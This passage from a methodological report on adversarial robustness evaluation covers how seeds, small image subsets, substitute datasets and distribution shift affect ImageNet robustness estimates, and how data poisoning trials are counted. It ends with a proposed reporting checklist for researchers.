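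Le and Cao found much larger variation. They trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, and tried to prove that each of 100 images had no adversarial example. The standard deviation across the networks was 0.057 points for ordinary accuracy and 28.9 points for certified robustness. On a dataset of Mars photographs, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. None of the 11 papers on certified robustness that they surveyed reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points.

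These figures are a poor guide to adversarially trained ImageNet models. Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training, which optimizes only accuracy and so lets robustness vary. Their MNIST results also depended strongly on the perturbation limit. Average certified robustness fell from 81.6% to 22.3% as the limit rose from 0.006 to 0.008, so networks that tolerate slightly different amounts of change can get very different scores. Robustness fell at a rate of about 116 percentage points per 1/255, compared with about 6 for the ConvNeXt-B that Singh and colleagues tested.

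### A worked example

The CIFAR-10 results for ADR show how the two terms of the formula compare. PGD training had a mean robust accuracy of 52.6% and a standard deviation of 0.18 points between runs. If the researchers used all 10,000 test images, v must lie between 0.216 and 0.249, because a larger share of changing outcomes would have made the runs differ by more than they did. Taking v as 0.22, the standard errors are

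```
one run:      √( 0.18² + 0.47² )      =  0.50 points

five runs:    √( 0.18² / 5 + 0.47² )  =  0.48 points
```

Training a model five times instead of once hardly improves the estimate of robust accuracy on images of this kind. The extra runs matter more when comparing two methods, because testing both on the same images removes much of the error due to the choice of images. ADR led PGD training by 2.3 points. Counting only variation between runs, the standard error of that lead is 0.10 points with five runs per method and would have been 0.22 with one. One run per method would have been enough to detect a lead this large.

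Many ImageNet gains are smaller. The next table shows the calculated difference, in percentage points, that two methods must have to be significantly different at the 5% level, assuming that variation between runs is the only source of error and its size is known.

| Runs per method | Standard deviation 0.2 | Standard deviation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

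*Generalist++* reports a gain of 0.92 points over ordinary adversarial training for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, measured with AutoAttack. If each figure comes from one run, the gain is convincing when the standard deviation is 0.2 points but could easily be chance when it is 0.6. The same is true of the 0.70 points that Singh and colleagues gained on a small network by strengthening the attack during training. A study with one run per method can't estimate the standard deviation and has to take it from another source. Three runs per method give an estimate, but one so rough that the required gain is about 40% larger than in the table.

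Choosing the best run biases the result upward. The best of five runs that differ only by chance is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.2 to 0.7 points for the values in the table. Le and Cao object to selecting the luckiest seed because this treats the seed as a setting to tune on the test results.

A standard deviation can also miss rare failures. A network trained with a single-step attack can suddenly lose all its robustness to PGD, which Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10, raising the step size from 10/255 to 16/255 reduced robust accuracy from 46.06% to 0.00%. If three runs of a method all succeed, its failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/3)).

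### Public checkpoints and fine-tuning

Researchers who can't train many models often download finished ones, called checkpoints. This works well for studying the models themselves, but they usually differ in more than one respect. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* uses four networks trained for the same perturbation limit of 4/255. Compared with the other three, the ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule, a different optimiser and weaker data augmentation. If the ResNet-101 is less robust, the cause could be its architecture or any of these differences.

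Some checkpoints may also be derived from others. The same study looked at the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench in February 2025 and set aside seven that were not independent of its four networks. Two were the study's own ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, two were smaller variants of them, and three used one of them as a component or starting point. Counting such entries separately overstates the evidence for a training method.

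Comparing checkpoints trained with the same recipe avoids some of this. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* uses seven convolutional networks that share a schedule, optimiser and training attack, plus additional ImageNet models trained with the same settings. Differences between these networks are more likely to come from the architecture, though each was trained only once.

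Fine-tuning starts from a trained network and makes it robust with comparatively little further training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* did this for its vision-language model on four H100 cards, with 9,000 updates on batches of 24 images and two attack steps each. That is 216,000 images, about a sixth of one ImageNet epoch. The result depends on the starting weights, so a comparison of two fine-tuning methods may not hold for another starting network. Runs that share a starting point are also likely to vary less than runs from scratch, so their standard deviation would understate how much results vary when the whole training process is repeated.

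Pretraining can also contaminate the test. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) uses Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, because adversarial training is slow. It uses an older version of the dataset because the newer one has images reshuffled between training and validation, so networks pretrained on ImageNet had already seen some of the validation images.

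### Shorter training, smaller images and fewer classes

A shorter schedule favours methods that learn quickly, so it can change which method looks best. In the published CIFAR-10 results, "free" training reached 46.3% robust accuracy and seven-step PGD training reached 45.8%. When Wong and colleagues retrained both with short schedules and faster arithmetic, PGD training reached 50.7% and "free" training 46.2%. The schedule isn't the only difference, because the published figures came from other architectures and somewhat weaker attacks. With the older schedules, PGD training took about seven times as long as "free" training to reach 45% robust accuracy, but with the new ones both took about 17 minutes.

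Another shortcut is to attack only some of the training images. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) adds this to "free" training on ImageNet and reports a speed-up of 1.2 times. The speed-up is probably small because "free" training already uses little compute for its attack.

Tiny ImageNet cuts ImageNet down to 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) uses it because the researchers had a single graphics card and ImageNet needs several. Tiny ImageNet images have about a twelfth as many pixels as the usual 224×224 ones, so a network can't rely on fine detail as much, and an attacker has fewer pixel values to alter.

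Restricted ImageNet keeps the full resolution but merges related ImageNet classes into nine broad groups, such as dogs and birds. It can still be too large to train on with limited hardware. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), seven-step PGD training on Restricted ImageNet did not finish on two graphics cards. The researchers estimated its training time and used a public pretrained network for that method, so their comparison includes a network they did not train.

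In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) tested whether training a network to resist blur, noise or rotation also makes it resist adversarial examples, and the reverse. They had to train separate networks on different combinations of perturbations, so they cut ImageNet further, to 10,000 images from each of five groups (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish), about 4% of the training set in total. This allowed "dozens of trainings in a reasonable amount of time", and they believed it did not make their results less general. Most of their results are for ResNet-18, and they report that ResNet-50 led to the same conclusions.

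Merging classes changes the task more than this suggests. In Ozbulak and colleagues' experiments, most successful attacks on canine images changed the prediction to another canine class. Such changes would rarely count as errors on a dataset with a single class for dogs. Networks therefore look more robust, and a defence that mainly prevents confusion between breeds would seem to help hardly at all. Random guessing is also right 20% of the time with five equal classes, compared with 0.1% with 1,000. The reduced dataset suits Laugros and colleagues' question about whether one kind of robustness brings another, but robustness scores on it are weak evidence of how robust networks are on ImageNet.

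Researchers also tune a method on CIFAR-10 and then train it once on ImageNet with similar settings. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) does this because ImageNet training takes so much computation, and acknowledges that tuning on ImageNet could improve the results. It compares its method with a public checkpoint of a PGD-trained network. A new method tested this way may look worse than it is, as may a baseline with untuned settings.

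### Whether rankings carry over to ImageNet

A substitute dataset doesn't have to give the right level of robustness if it ranks training methods correctly. The clearest evidence on this comes from Shafahi and colleagues, who compared "free" training (four repeats per batch) with two-step PGD training on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet figures come from *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, which used eight repeats and may have used more attack steps.

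| Dataset | "Free" training | PGD training | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20.1% | 16.5% | "free", by 3.6 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 14.3% | 21.6% | PGD, by 7.3 points |
| ImageNet | 31.8% | 36.3% | PGD, by 4.5 points |

The two methods rank in the opposite order on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the differences are several times larger than the usual variation between runs. The networks and probably the perturbation limits also differed, so the dataset may not be the only cause. A researcher who had tested the methods only on CIFAR-100 would have chosen the one that did worse on ImageNet. Tests on Tiny ImageNet would have favored the better one, but one case is weak evidence that they generally do.

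Training shortcuts that work on CIFAR-10 don't always work on ImageNet. Wong and colleagues' faster schedule barely changed the robust accuracy of "free" training on CIFAR-10, but applying their techniques to "free" training on ImageNet reduced its performance.

*Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* reports similar trends on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet relative to PGD training. On ImageNet, its method kept 40.4% accuracy against a single-step transfer attack, compared with 47.4% for PGD training. A seven-point gap is easier to reproduce on another dataset than a one-point gap. Many papers report gains of only about one point, and these few comparisons give no reason to expect methods that close to rank in the same order on ImageNet.

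### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker changes some of the training images instead of the test image. A triggerless attack tries to make the trained network misclassify one chosen image, called the target. A backdoor attack makes it misclassify any image that carries a trigger, such as a small patch. Testing either kind takes several steps:

1. The researcher picks a target image or class at random, and the class that the network should mistake it for.
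2. The attack alters a small number of training images, usually within a perturbation limit.
3. The researcher trains a network on the data, including the altered images.
4. The trial succeeds if the network makes the intended mistake.

Each trial of a poisoning attack requires a new training run, or at least retraining part of a network, and a triggerless attack yields one success or failure per trial. The standard error therefore depends on the number of trials rather than the number of images. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2020) found that earlier papers had used very few trials. Feature Collision, which makes the network's internal representations of the altered images resemble that of the target, was tested with 30 trials per experiment, and Convex Polytope, a related attack, with 50. Hidden Trigger, a backdoor attack, was tested with ten trials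 using random pairs of classes on CIFAR-10. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials for most tests and 25 for training from scratch on Tiny ImageNet.

The table shows values calculated from these numbers. The middle column is the 95% Wilson interval if half the trials succeed, and the last column is the highest success rate compatible with no successes.

| Trials | Interval at 50% success | Upper limit if no trial succeeds |
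|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% | 26% |
| 25 | 32% to 68% | 11% |
| 30 | 33% to 67% | 10% |
| 50 | 37% to 63% | 6% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 3% |

In the Tiny ImageNet test with models trained from scratch, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%) and Witches' Brew in eight (32%). That 12-point difference has an unpaired standard error of 13.6 points, so it doesn't establish which attack is stronger. On CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew was clearly stronger against models trained from scratch, succeeding in 26% of trials compared with 2.3% for Bullseye Polytope. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave every attack the same randomly chosen targets, which would also allow a paired comparison.

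The intervals assume that the trials are a random sample, but the trials in the early papers were not. Feature Collision mostly used the frog and aeroplane classes, and Convex Polytope used ships and frogs. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that success rates changed dramatically when the pairs of classes were chosen at random. Both early papers also used the same pretrained networks in every trial, so their results included no variation between training runs. In their comparisons of experimental settings, Schwarzschild and colleagues drew one of ten pretrained networks for each trial. This includes some of that variation, but with only ten networks, adding more trials eventually stops reducing the error it contributes.

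Retraining only the last layer of a network takes much less compute per trial, but it can greatly change the measured success rate. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of CIFAR-10 trials when the attacker knew the pretrained network and the victim retrained only its last layer, but in only 2.3% when the victim trained the whole network from scratch. Rankings also changed between datasets. With last-layer retraining, Convex Polytope beat Feature Collision by 33% to 22% on CIFAR-10 but lost by 14% to 49% on Tiny ImageNet. With 100 trials, only the Tiny ImageNet result is clear, because the CIFAR-10 difference is less than two standard errors.

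A hundred trials, each training an ImageNet network from scratch, would take about 50 days on Wong and colleagues' four-GPU machine, assuming 12 hours per network. For an attack that works half the time, the measured success rate would still have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

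## Whether ImageNet results hold for other images

A random subset of ImageNet supports an estimate for the whole validation set. Whether a model is equally robust on photographs from another source is a separate question, and random sampling doesn't answer it. Applying a subset result to other images adds a third part to the error:

```
measured RA on the subset − true RA on the other images

  =  sampling error  +  weak-attack bias

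  +  (true RA on the full ImageNet set − true RA on the other images)
```

Attacking more validation images leaves the last term unchanged. The only way to measure that term is to attack the other images too.

### A million images from the web

Xie and colleagues built a set of one million images, called CC1M, from Conceptual Captions 3M, a collection of web images with captions. They selected the images in three steps:

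1. They removed placeholders that say an image is unavailable, because many of the links had expired.
2. They removed images without meaningful content, such as random icons.
3. They calculated each image's local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how quickly the number of similar images grows with distance. They measured similarity with CLIP, a model that matches images and text, and kept the million images whose values were closest to the median.

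The last step removes unusual images, so CC1M is not a random sample of the web or even of the original collection.

CC1M has captions but no ImageNet labels, so nobody can say whether a model's answer is correct. Xie and colleagues therefore used relative robustness, which asks whether the attack can change the model's own prediction:

```
relative robustness = (1/N) · Σᵢ  min { 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = f(xᵢ) ]  :  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }
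```

Relative robustness differs from robust accuracy only in using the prediction f(xᵢ) in place of the correct label yᵢ. A wrong prediction that the attack doesn't change counts as a success, so relative robustness is never lower than robust accuracy on the same images under the same attack.

Under 100 steps of the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), the five highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench had relative robustness above 59% on ImageNet and below 19% on CC1M. The models also ranked in a different order on CC1M than on ImageNet.

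### A small sample gives the same low figure

Xie and colleagues' supplementary results contradict their interpretation of this as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. On a random 10,000 of the million images, relative robustness under AutoAttack was already only 16.3% to 17.6%. The table shows some of their results on CC1M, in percent.

| Model | PGD, cross-entropy | PMA | AutoAttack |
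|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 20.66 | 16.54 | 16.30 |
| MixedNUTS | 29.46 | 17.40 | 16.64 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 20.26 | 16.92 | 16.78 |
| ConvNeXt-L + CS | 22.76 | 18.00 | 17.58 |
| Swin-B | 22.24 | 16.64 | 16.54 |

Every column of the complete table, including AutoAttack's, seems to come from about 5,000 images. The table has 45 values across nine attacks, and 44 of those values are multiples of 0.02, which is how many percentage points one image accounts for in a set of 5,000. The paper mentions the 10,000 images only in connection with AutoAttack, so its text alone would allow the other columns to come from the full million.

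This allows a comparison between the small sample and the million images. PGD's figures were 3.56 to 11.86 points higher than PMA's in the million-image evaluation, and they are 3.34 to 12.06 points higher in the table, which uses 5,000 images. The ends of the two ranges differ by about 0.2 points, which is less than the standard error of the gaps on 5,000 images. Assuming that PMA breaks every image that PGD does, that standard error is 0.25 points for the smallest gap and 0.46 for the largest.

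The fall must come from the kind of image rather than the number of images. It was more than 40 points, while the standard error at a relative robustness of 17% is 0.5 points for 5,000 images and 0.04 points for a million. Even 100 random images from CC1M would have revealed the fall, since their standard error would have been only about 4 points.

The million images are more useful for ranking the models. The five models' AutoAttack figures are within 1.3 points of each other. If two models differ on 6% of the images, a lead must exceed 0.7 points to be significant on 5,000 images, but only 0.05 points on a million (calculated here). The 5,000 images are therefore enough to distinguish ConvNeXt-L + CS from the other four models, but not to rank those four.

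How much a weak attack overestimates robustness also depended on the images. For the same five models on ImageNet, robust accuracy was 1.9 to 8.9 points higher under PGD than under PMA, and the gap was smaller than on CC1M for every model. A laboratory that has measured a low-compute attack's overestimate on ImageNet can't assume that it will be as small on other images.

### Images that belong to no ImageNet class

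Many web images show nothing that belongs to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A classifier still has to choose a class for a photograph of a crowd, for example, and it will often give several classes similar scores. A small change to the image is then enough to alter the prediction, and relative robustness counts this as a failure even though no class was correct. It also counts a failure when a photograph shows objects from two ImageNet classes and the prediction switches from one to the other.

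ImageNet results give some idea of how large this effect could be. Swin-B classifies 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly without an attack and 54.4% under PMA, so 71% of its correct predictions stay the same under attack. If its relative robustness on ImageNet were 60%, the remaining 5.6 points would have to come from the 23.8% of images that it misclassifies, and only about 24% of its wrong predictions would stay the same. That is much closer to its 16.6% on CC1M than to 71%. Predictions may be fragile on CC1M mainly because the model doesn't recognise what the images show.

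If, hypothetically, a quarter of the CC1M images belonged to an ImageNet class and 59% of predictions on them survived, compared with 3% on the rest, the overall figure would be 17%. The model would then be as robust on CC1M images that show an ImageNet class as it is on ImageNet. The published averages can't distinguish this case from one in which robustness fell equally on all images. Labelling 1,000 random CC1M images by whether they show an ImageNet class, then calculating relative robustness for each group, could show which is closer to the truth.

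Xie and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and ran a supplementary experiment with CLIP to address it. CLIP had to pick each image's own caption from the 32 captions in a batch, so every image had a correct answer.

| Perturbation limit | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under PMA |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 73.74% | 73.74% |
| 1/255 | 26.22% | 21.16% |
| 2/255 | 13.12% | 9.40% |
| 3/255 | 7.42% | 5.45% |

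The experiment shows that PMA is also the stronger attack when the task fits the images. It doesn't explain the fall from 59% to below 19%, because it tests a different model on a different task and has no counterpart on ImageNet. The paper doesn't describe this CLIP model as adversarially trained, and a model without such training would do badly under attack on almost any images. The accuracies also depend on the batch size, since choosing among 1,000 captions is harder than choosing among 32.

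### New photographs of the same classes

New test sets with ImageNet labels avoid the problem of missing classes. ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new images, is the closest to the original. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating the steps that had produced the validation set. Like the makers of ImageNet, they took photographs from Flickr. They used photographs from a similar period and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

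Accuracy without an attack fell by about 11 to 14 points on the new images that Recht and colleagues collected. NASNet went from 82.5% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Sampling error could account for only about one point. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level, so small decisions about which photographs to keep probably caused most of the drop.

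The standard error of 0.22 points for images outside the validation set assumes that they were collected by exactly the same process as the validation images. Even a careful attempt to repeat that process changed clean accuracy by about 50 times that standard error, so a claim about ImageNet-like photographs in general is much less certain than the formula implies.

Adversarially trained models seem to lose about as much clean accuracy on ImageNetV2 as other models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares each model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 with the accuracy predicted by the trend among ordinary models. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a perturbation limit of 8/255 was 1.35 points above its prediction, and three other adversarially trained versions were within about 0.3 points of their predictions.

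Robust accuracy on new images is harder to predict, because a photograph can be easy to recognise and still easy to attack. In the largest study, *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For ImageNet, they used four other image sets (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet) and 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Each model needed 80 evaluations, so they replaced AutoAttack with an attack that gave similar results and was about 32 times as fast.

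The ImageNet models lost an average of 27 points of robust accuracy on these images, so robust accuracy can fall a lot even when the images belong to ImageNet classes. But the average gives half its weight to the corruptions and only an eighth to ImageNetV2, which is much more like the original set than foggy or blurred images are. The fall on ImageNetV2 alone could be far smaller than 27 points.

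Li and colleagues also found that robust accuracy on the original images is a good linear predictor of robust accuracy on most of the altered sets. The line fitted for ImageNet predicts that a model with perfect robust accuracy on the original images would reach only 43% on altered ones. This is a long extrapolation, since the best models on RobustBench are at about 60%, but it shows how slowly gains on ImageNet carry over. For fog, ten additional points on the original images brought only about one point on the altered images.

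The linear relationship is less useful for choosing between good models. When Li and colleagues excluded the worst models, the relationship weakened further on the sets where it was already weak, including ImageNet-A. Individual methods can also deviate from it. One CIFAR-10 defence lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with 9 on average.

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained models on several kinds of images and found that robustness carried over to a kind not used in training. This more positive result is compatible with the 27-point fall, because robustness can carry over and still be lower, and most of Li and colleagues' models had only one source of training images. How well robustness carried over had little to do with how similar the images looked, so visual similarity to ImageNet is not a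 good reason to expect similar robustness.

Retraining on the new images may not restore robustness either. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) altered the images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 without changing their meaning and retrained the models each time. Robustness could still change drastically, so a training method's result on ImageNet may depend partly on the properties of ImageNet's images.

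To measure the fall on ImageNetV2, a study has to attack ImageNetV2 and the original validation set in the same way. Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, attacked four ordinary networks on ImageNetV2 because the networks' designers had not had access to those images, but they didn't attack the original validation set. One of their PGD attacks succeeded on 94.5% of images when it processed them one at a time and on 85.5% in batches of 128, because the code averaged the loss over the batch, which shrank each image's gradient. A study that used different batch sizes for the two sets could mistake such a difference for an effect of the images.

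If the same attack were run on 5,000 validation images and all 10,000 ImageNetV2 images, the difference in robust accuracy would have a standard error of at most 0.9 percentage points (arithmetic). That is small enough to easily detect a drop as large as the one in clean accuracy.

### Fitting to a fixed set of images

Researchers have tested models on the same ImageNet images for years, and those who work on robustness often use the same 5,000. They keep the versions of their methods that score best on these images, so part of a method's lead may not carry over to other images.

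The likely size of this effect follows from the paired comparison. If two equally good versions differ on a share d of the n images, the difference between their scores has a variance of d/n, and each version contributes half of it. The best of k such versions then scores too high by about

```
E(k) · √( d / 2n )
```

where E(k) is the average maximum of k random draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.87 for 20 draws. The table shows the result for the best of 20 versions that differ on 6% of images (arithmetic).

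| Images | Expected overstatement, points |
|---|---|
| 128 | 2.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 0.1 |

Choosing among 20 versions on 5,000 images can produce an apparent gain of half a point, about as large as many published improvements. This effect is too small to explain the two-point gaps between RobustBench and the evaluation by Xie and colleagues.

For clean accuracy, Recht and colleagues found little sign of overfitting to the ImageNet validation set. Each additional percentage point of accuracy on that set corresponded to 1.11 points on ImageNetV2, and the order of the models hardly changed. If overfitting were widespread, later models' advantage should have shrunk on the new images, because those models had been through more rounds of tuning on the validation set.

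The results for robust accuracy neither confirm nor rule out fitting to the test set. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' best model had 70.7% robust accuracy on the original images and 44.4% on the altered ones. A small network with "fast" training fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. The better model's lead thus shrank from 27.4 points to 19.1. Fitting to the test set could cause this, but so could noise or fog alone. The better model also kept a larger share of its robust accuracy, 63% against 58%.

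A more direct test would be to attack the 45,000 validation images that are not on RobustBench's list. They have the same origin as the 5,000 on it, so if leads are systematically smaller on the 45,000, fitting to the list is the likely reason. The test would need many pairs of models. If two models differ on 12% of images, the standard error of the change in their lead is 0.5 points, as large as the effect, even with all 45,000 images.

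Croce and colleagues warn of a different kind of fitting, in which new defences adapt to AutoAttack. They invite outside researchers to test entries with attacks designed for each defence. Testing on new images would not reveal such fitting if the evaluation still used AutoAttack.

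## What to report when compute is limited

Readers can still judge the result of an attack on only part of ImageNet if the authors report how they chose the images, how strong the attack was and what they left untested. Published guidelines cover the attack in detail but contain very little about the choice of images.

### What the existing guidelines ask for

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a checklist of common mistakes in testing defences. They ask authors to state what the attacker knows and may change, design attacks for the particular defence, report clean accuracy and all attack settings, and release the code and trained model. They also ask for results to be calculated per image, counting an image as broken if any attack breaks it. To check that an attack has converged, they recommend doubling the number of steps and seeing whether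 the success rate rises.

No item in Carlini and colleagues' checklist covers how many images to attack, how to choose them or how to report sampling error, probably because they regard sampling as the easy part of an evaluation. They write that a few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate average-case robustness, but that sampling doesn't work for the worst case. To check the attack itself, they accept a few images for a convergence plot and about a hundred for a test with random noise.

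Under one reporting rule, if a later attack has lowered an older defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, authors should quote the 80%. But that figure may come from different images, so a fair comparison on a subset requires rerunning the later attack on that subset.

Tramèr and colleagues ask authors to focus on adaptive attacks, which are built for one particular defence, and to move all other attacks to an appendix. They give no advice on how many images to test or how to choose them. AutoAttack's designers had tested four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. On two of those four, AutoAttack succeeded only partially, while an adaptive attack succeeded completely.

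RobustBench settles the choice of images by publishing a list. Croce and colleagues also made AutoAttack flag a result as possibly unreliable when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. They added this warning because of k-Winners-Take-All, a defence whose output jumps after tiny changes to the image, which makes its gradients useless. AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy to 18.50%, with Square Attack responsible for more than ten percentage points of the reduction. Running Square Attack from 30 starting points reduced it to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained version of the defence to 0.16%.

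This warning is much less reliable on a small subset. Triggering it takes 11 additional successes with 5,000 images, but only one with 100. If Square Attack would break another 1% of the full set, five times the threshold, a random sample of 100 images would include none of those images 37% of the time, and no warning would appear. If it would break only another 0.1%, half the threshold, the warning would still appear about 10% of the time (both probabilities are calculated). Small studies should therefore report how many images only Square Attack broke.

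NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist that it publishes with the paper. In an older version, NeurIPS asked whether authors had reported error bars, "e.g., with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times", and the total amount of compute. It didn't ask how many test images they had used. The closest question was about training details and gave data splits as an example. In its guidelines for that year, NeurIPS (2022) also told authors to state which experiments are reproducible if only some are, but this rule applies to subsets of experiments, not of images.

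The current version includes a question about which source of variability an error bar covers. According to the guidelines reproduced in *paper information checklist*, authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a reason, and one suggested reason is that error bars would take too much computation. This can justify not retraining an ImageNet model five times, but it doesn't justify leaving out the interval for the choice of images, which authors can calculate from results they already have.

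### How often papers follow the guidelines

The best evidence concerns adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences tested with them rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet the researchers broke all thirteen of the defences they examined. Many papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. The researchers picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result doesn't imply that every defence of the time would have failed. It does show that authors can formally follow a guideline and still greatly overestimate robustness.

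Authors had become more open with their code, and all thirteen teams had published theirs or supplied it on request. Trained models were shared less consistently. When Croce and colleagues counted, RobustBench's public collection held 39 of the 63 models on its main CIFAR-10 leaderboard and five of the six on the ImageNet one. Some of the missing models may have been available elsewhere, because the collection accepted only models written for one software library.

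Independent checks were rarer. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper set out to re-evaluate earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

Intervals seem uncommon. None of the 11 papers on certified robustness that Le and Cao surveyed reported any. No one seems to have counted how many ImageNet papers publish image IDs, per-image outcomes or intervals. Even careful papers can leave out basic details, such as the image count in Xie and colleagues' ImageNet comparison and the per-image outcomes for DiffPure.

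### A reporting list

Authors can provide everything on this list without running more attacks. Most of it can go in an appendix, which doesn't count towards the nine-page limit that NeurIPS (2026) sets for the main text.

1. *How the authors selected the images, and the image IDs.* The selection rule tells readers which larger set the sample represents. The IDs let another laboratory attack the same images. A random seed alone is less reliable, because another version of the software may draw different images from it. Authors should also state whether they chose the images before running any attack.

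2. *The number of images before and after each filter.* A paper that mentions "1,000 images" may have drawn 1,000, or may have kept drawing until 1,000 passed a filter. Readers need both numbers to convert an attack success rate into robust accuracy. If the filter depends on several models, they also need to know which ones.

3. *Clean accuracy on the subset and on the full set.* The full-set figure takes one forward pass per image, and comparing the two can reveal mistakes. For a model with 76% clean accuracy, a random 1,000 images should give a figure within about 2.6 points of the full set's in 95% of draws. A larger gap suggests that the images are not a random sample or that the preprocessing differs.

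4. *The outcome for each image.* This allows a paired comparison with models that don't exist yet. For four attacks on 1,000 images, the results fit into 500 bytes if each takes one bit. When attacks run in sequence, it is enough to record which one first succeeded.

5. *All attack settings and the total number of attack steps.* The name of an attack isn't enough. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence whose designers had tested it with what they called PGD, but their code didn't take the sign of the gradient. In one test this attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% with another loss, although the two losses usually give similar results. The paper didn't define PGD, so the researchers found the cause only by reading the code.

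6. *Intervals, and paired tests for comparisons.* Each error bar needs a label that says whether it covers the choice of images, the attack's random starting points or repeated training. These errors can differ greatly in size.

7. *The number of training runs per method.* With only one run, the result is stronger evidence about that network than about the training method.

8. *The compute used, including failed attempts.* A total that covers only the final run understates what it would take to repeat the project. The number of abandoned versions also shows how much chance the authors had to pick a lucky one. Failed attacks are useful to report for another reason. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that evaluations stayed weak partly because earlier papers had described only the attack that finally worked, so readers couldn't learn how to develop one.

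9. *Which claims the authors tested only at reduced scale.* Tramèr and colleagues do this themselves. They lowered one defence to 43.9% and wrote that more repetitions would probably lower it further, but that the defence was too slow to try. For another, they tested a slow variant only with the attack they had developed for a faster one. They left out its adversarially trained version, which would have taken about ten years of processor time to train. Readers can tell from this which figures are likely to fall under further testing.

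### Rewriting a typical sentence

Many papers describe their test set in a sentence such as "We evaluate on 1,000 random images due to computational cost." It gives no reason why 1,000 images should be enough for the authors' claim. It also leaves open whether they drew the images before or after removing misclassified ones, and whether every model faced the same images. An adequate version, with invented figures, could read:

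> We drew 1,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at random before running any attack, and tested both models on all of them with the same code. The repository contains the image IDs and the outcome for each image. Our model classifies 76.4% of these images correctly without an attack (76.1% on the full set) and 54.2% under standard AutoAttack at 4/255 (95% interval for the choice of images: 51.1% to 57.3%). The baseline scores 50.1% under the same attack. Only one of the models is correct on 121 images, and it is ours on 81 of them, so our lead is 4.1 points (95% interval: 2.0 to 6.2). We trained each model once, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs. We also ran APGD-T with twice as many steps on 200 randomly chosen images that our model had classified correctly under AutoAttack, and it still classified all of them correctly. The two evaluations took about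 10 million forward and backward passes. Development took another 60 GPU-hours, including six abandoned versions, which we tested on other images. We tested our model's individual components only with PGD on 200 images, which is enough to detect large effects.

A reader can now check most of the claims. The 1,000 images are enough for this comparison because the lead is about four points, but a lead of one point would require more. By the rule of three, the longer attack would probably break at most 1.5% of the survivors, lowering robust accuracy by at most about 0.8 points. A different kind of attack could lower it further.

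If space is short, the main text needs only the number of images, the selection rule, the attack, the two accuracies and the interval for the lead.

### Small prompt sets in language-model research

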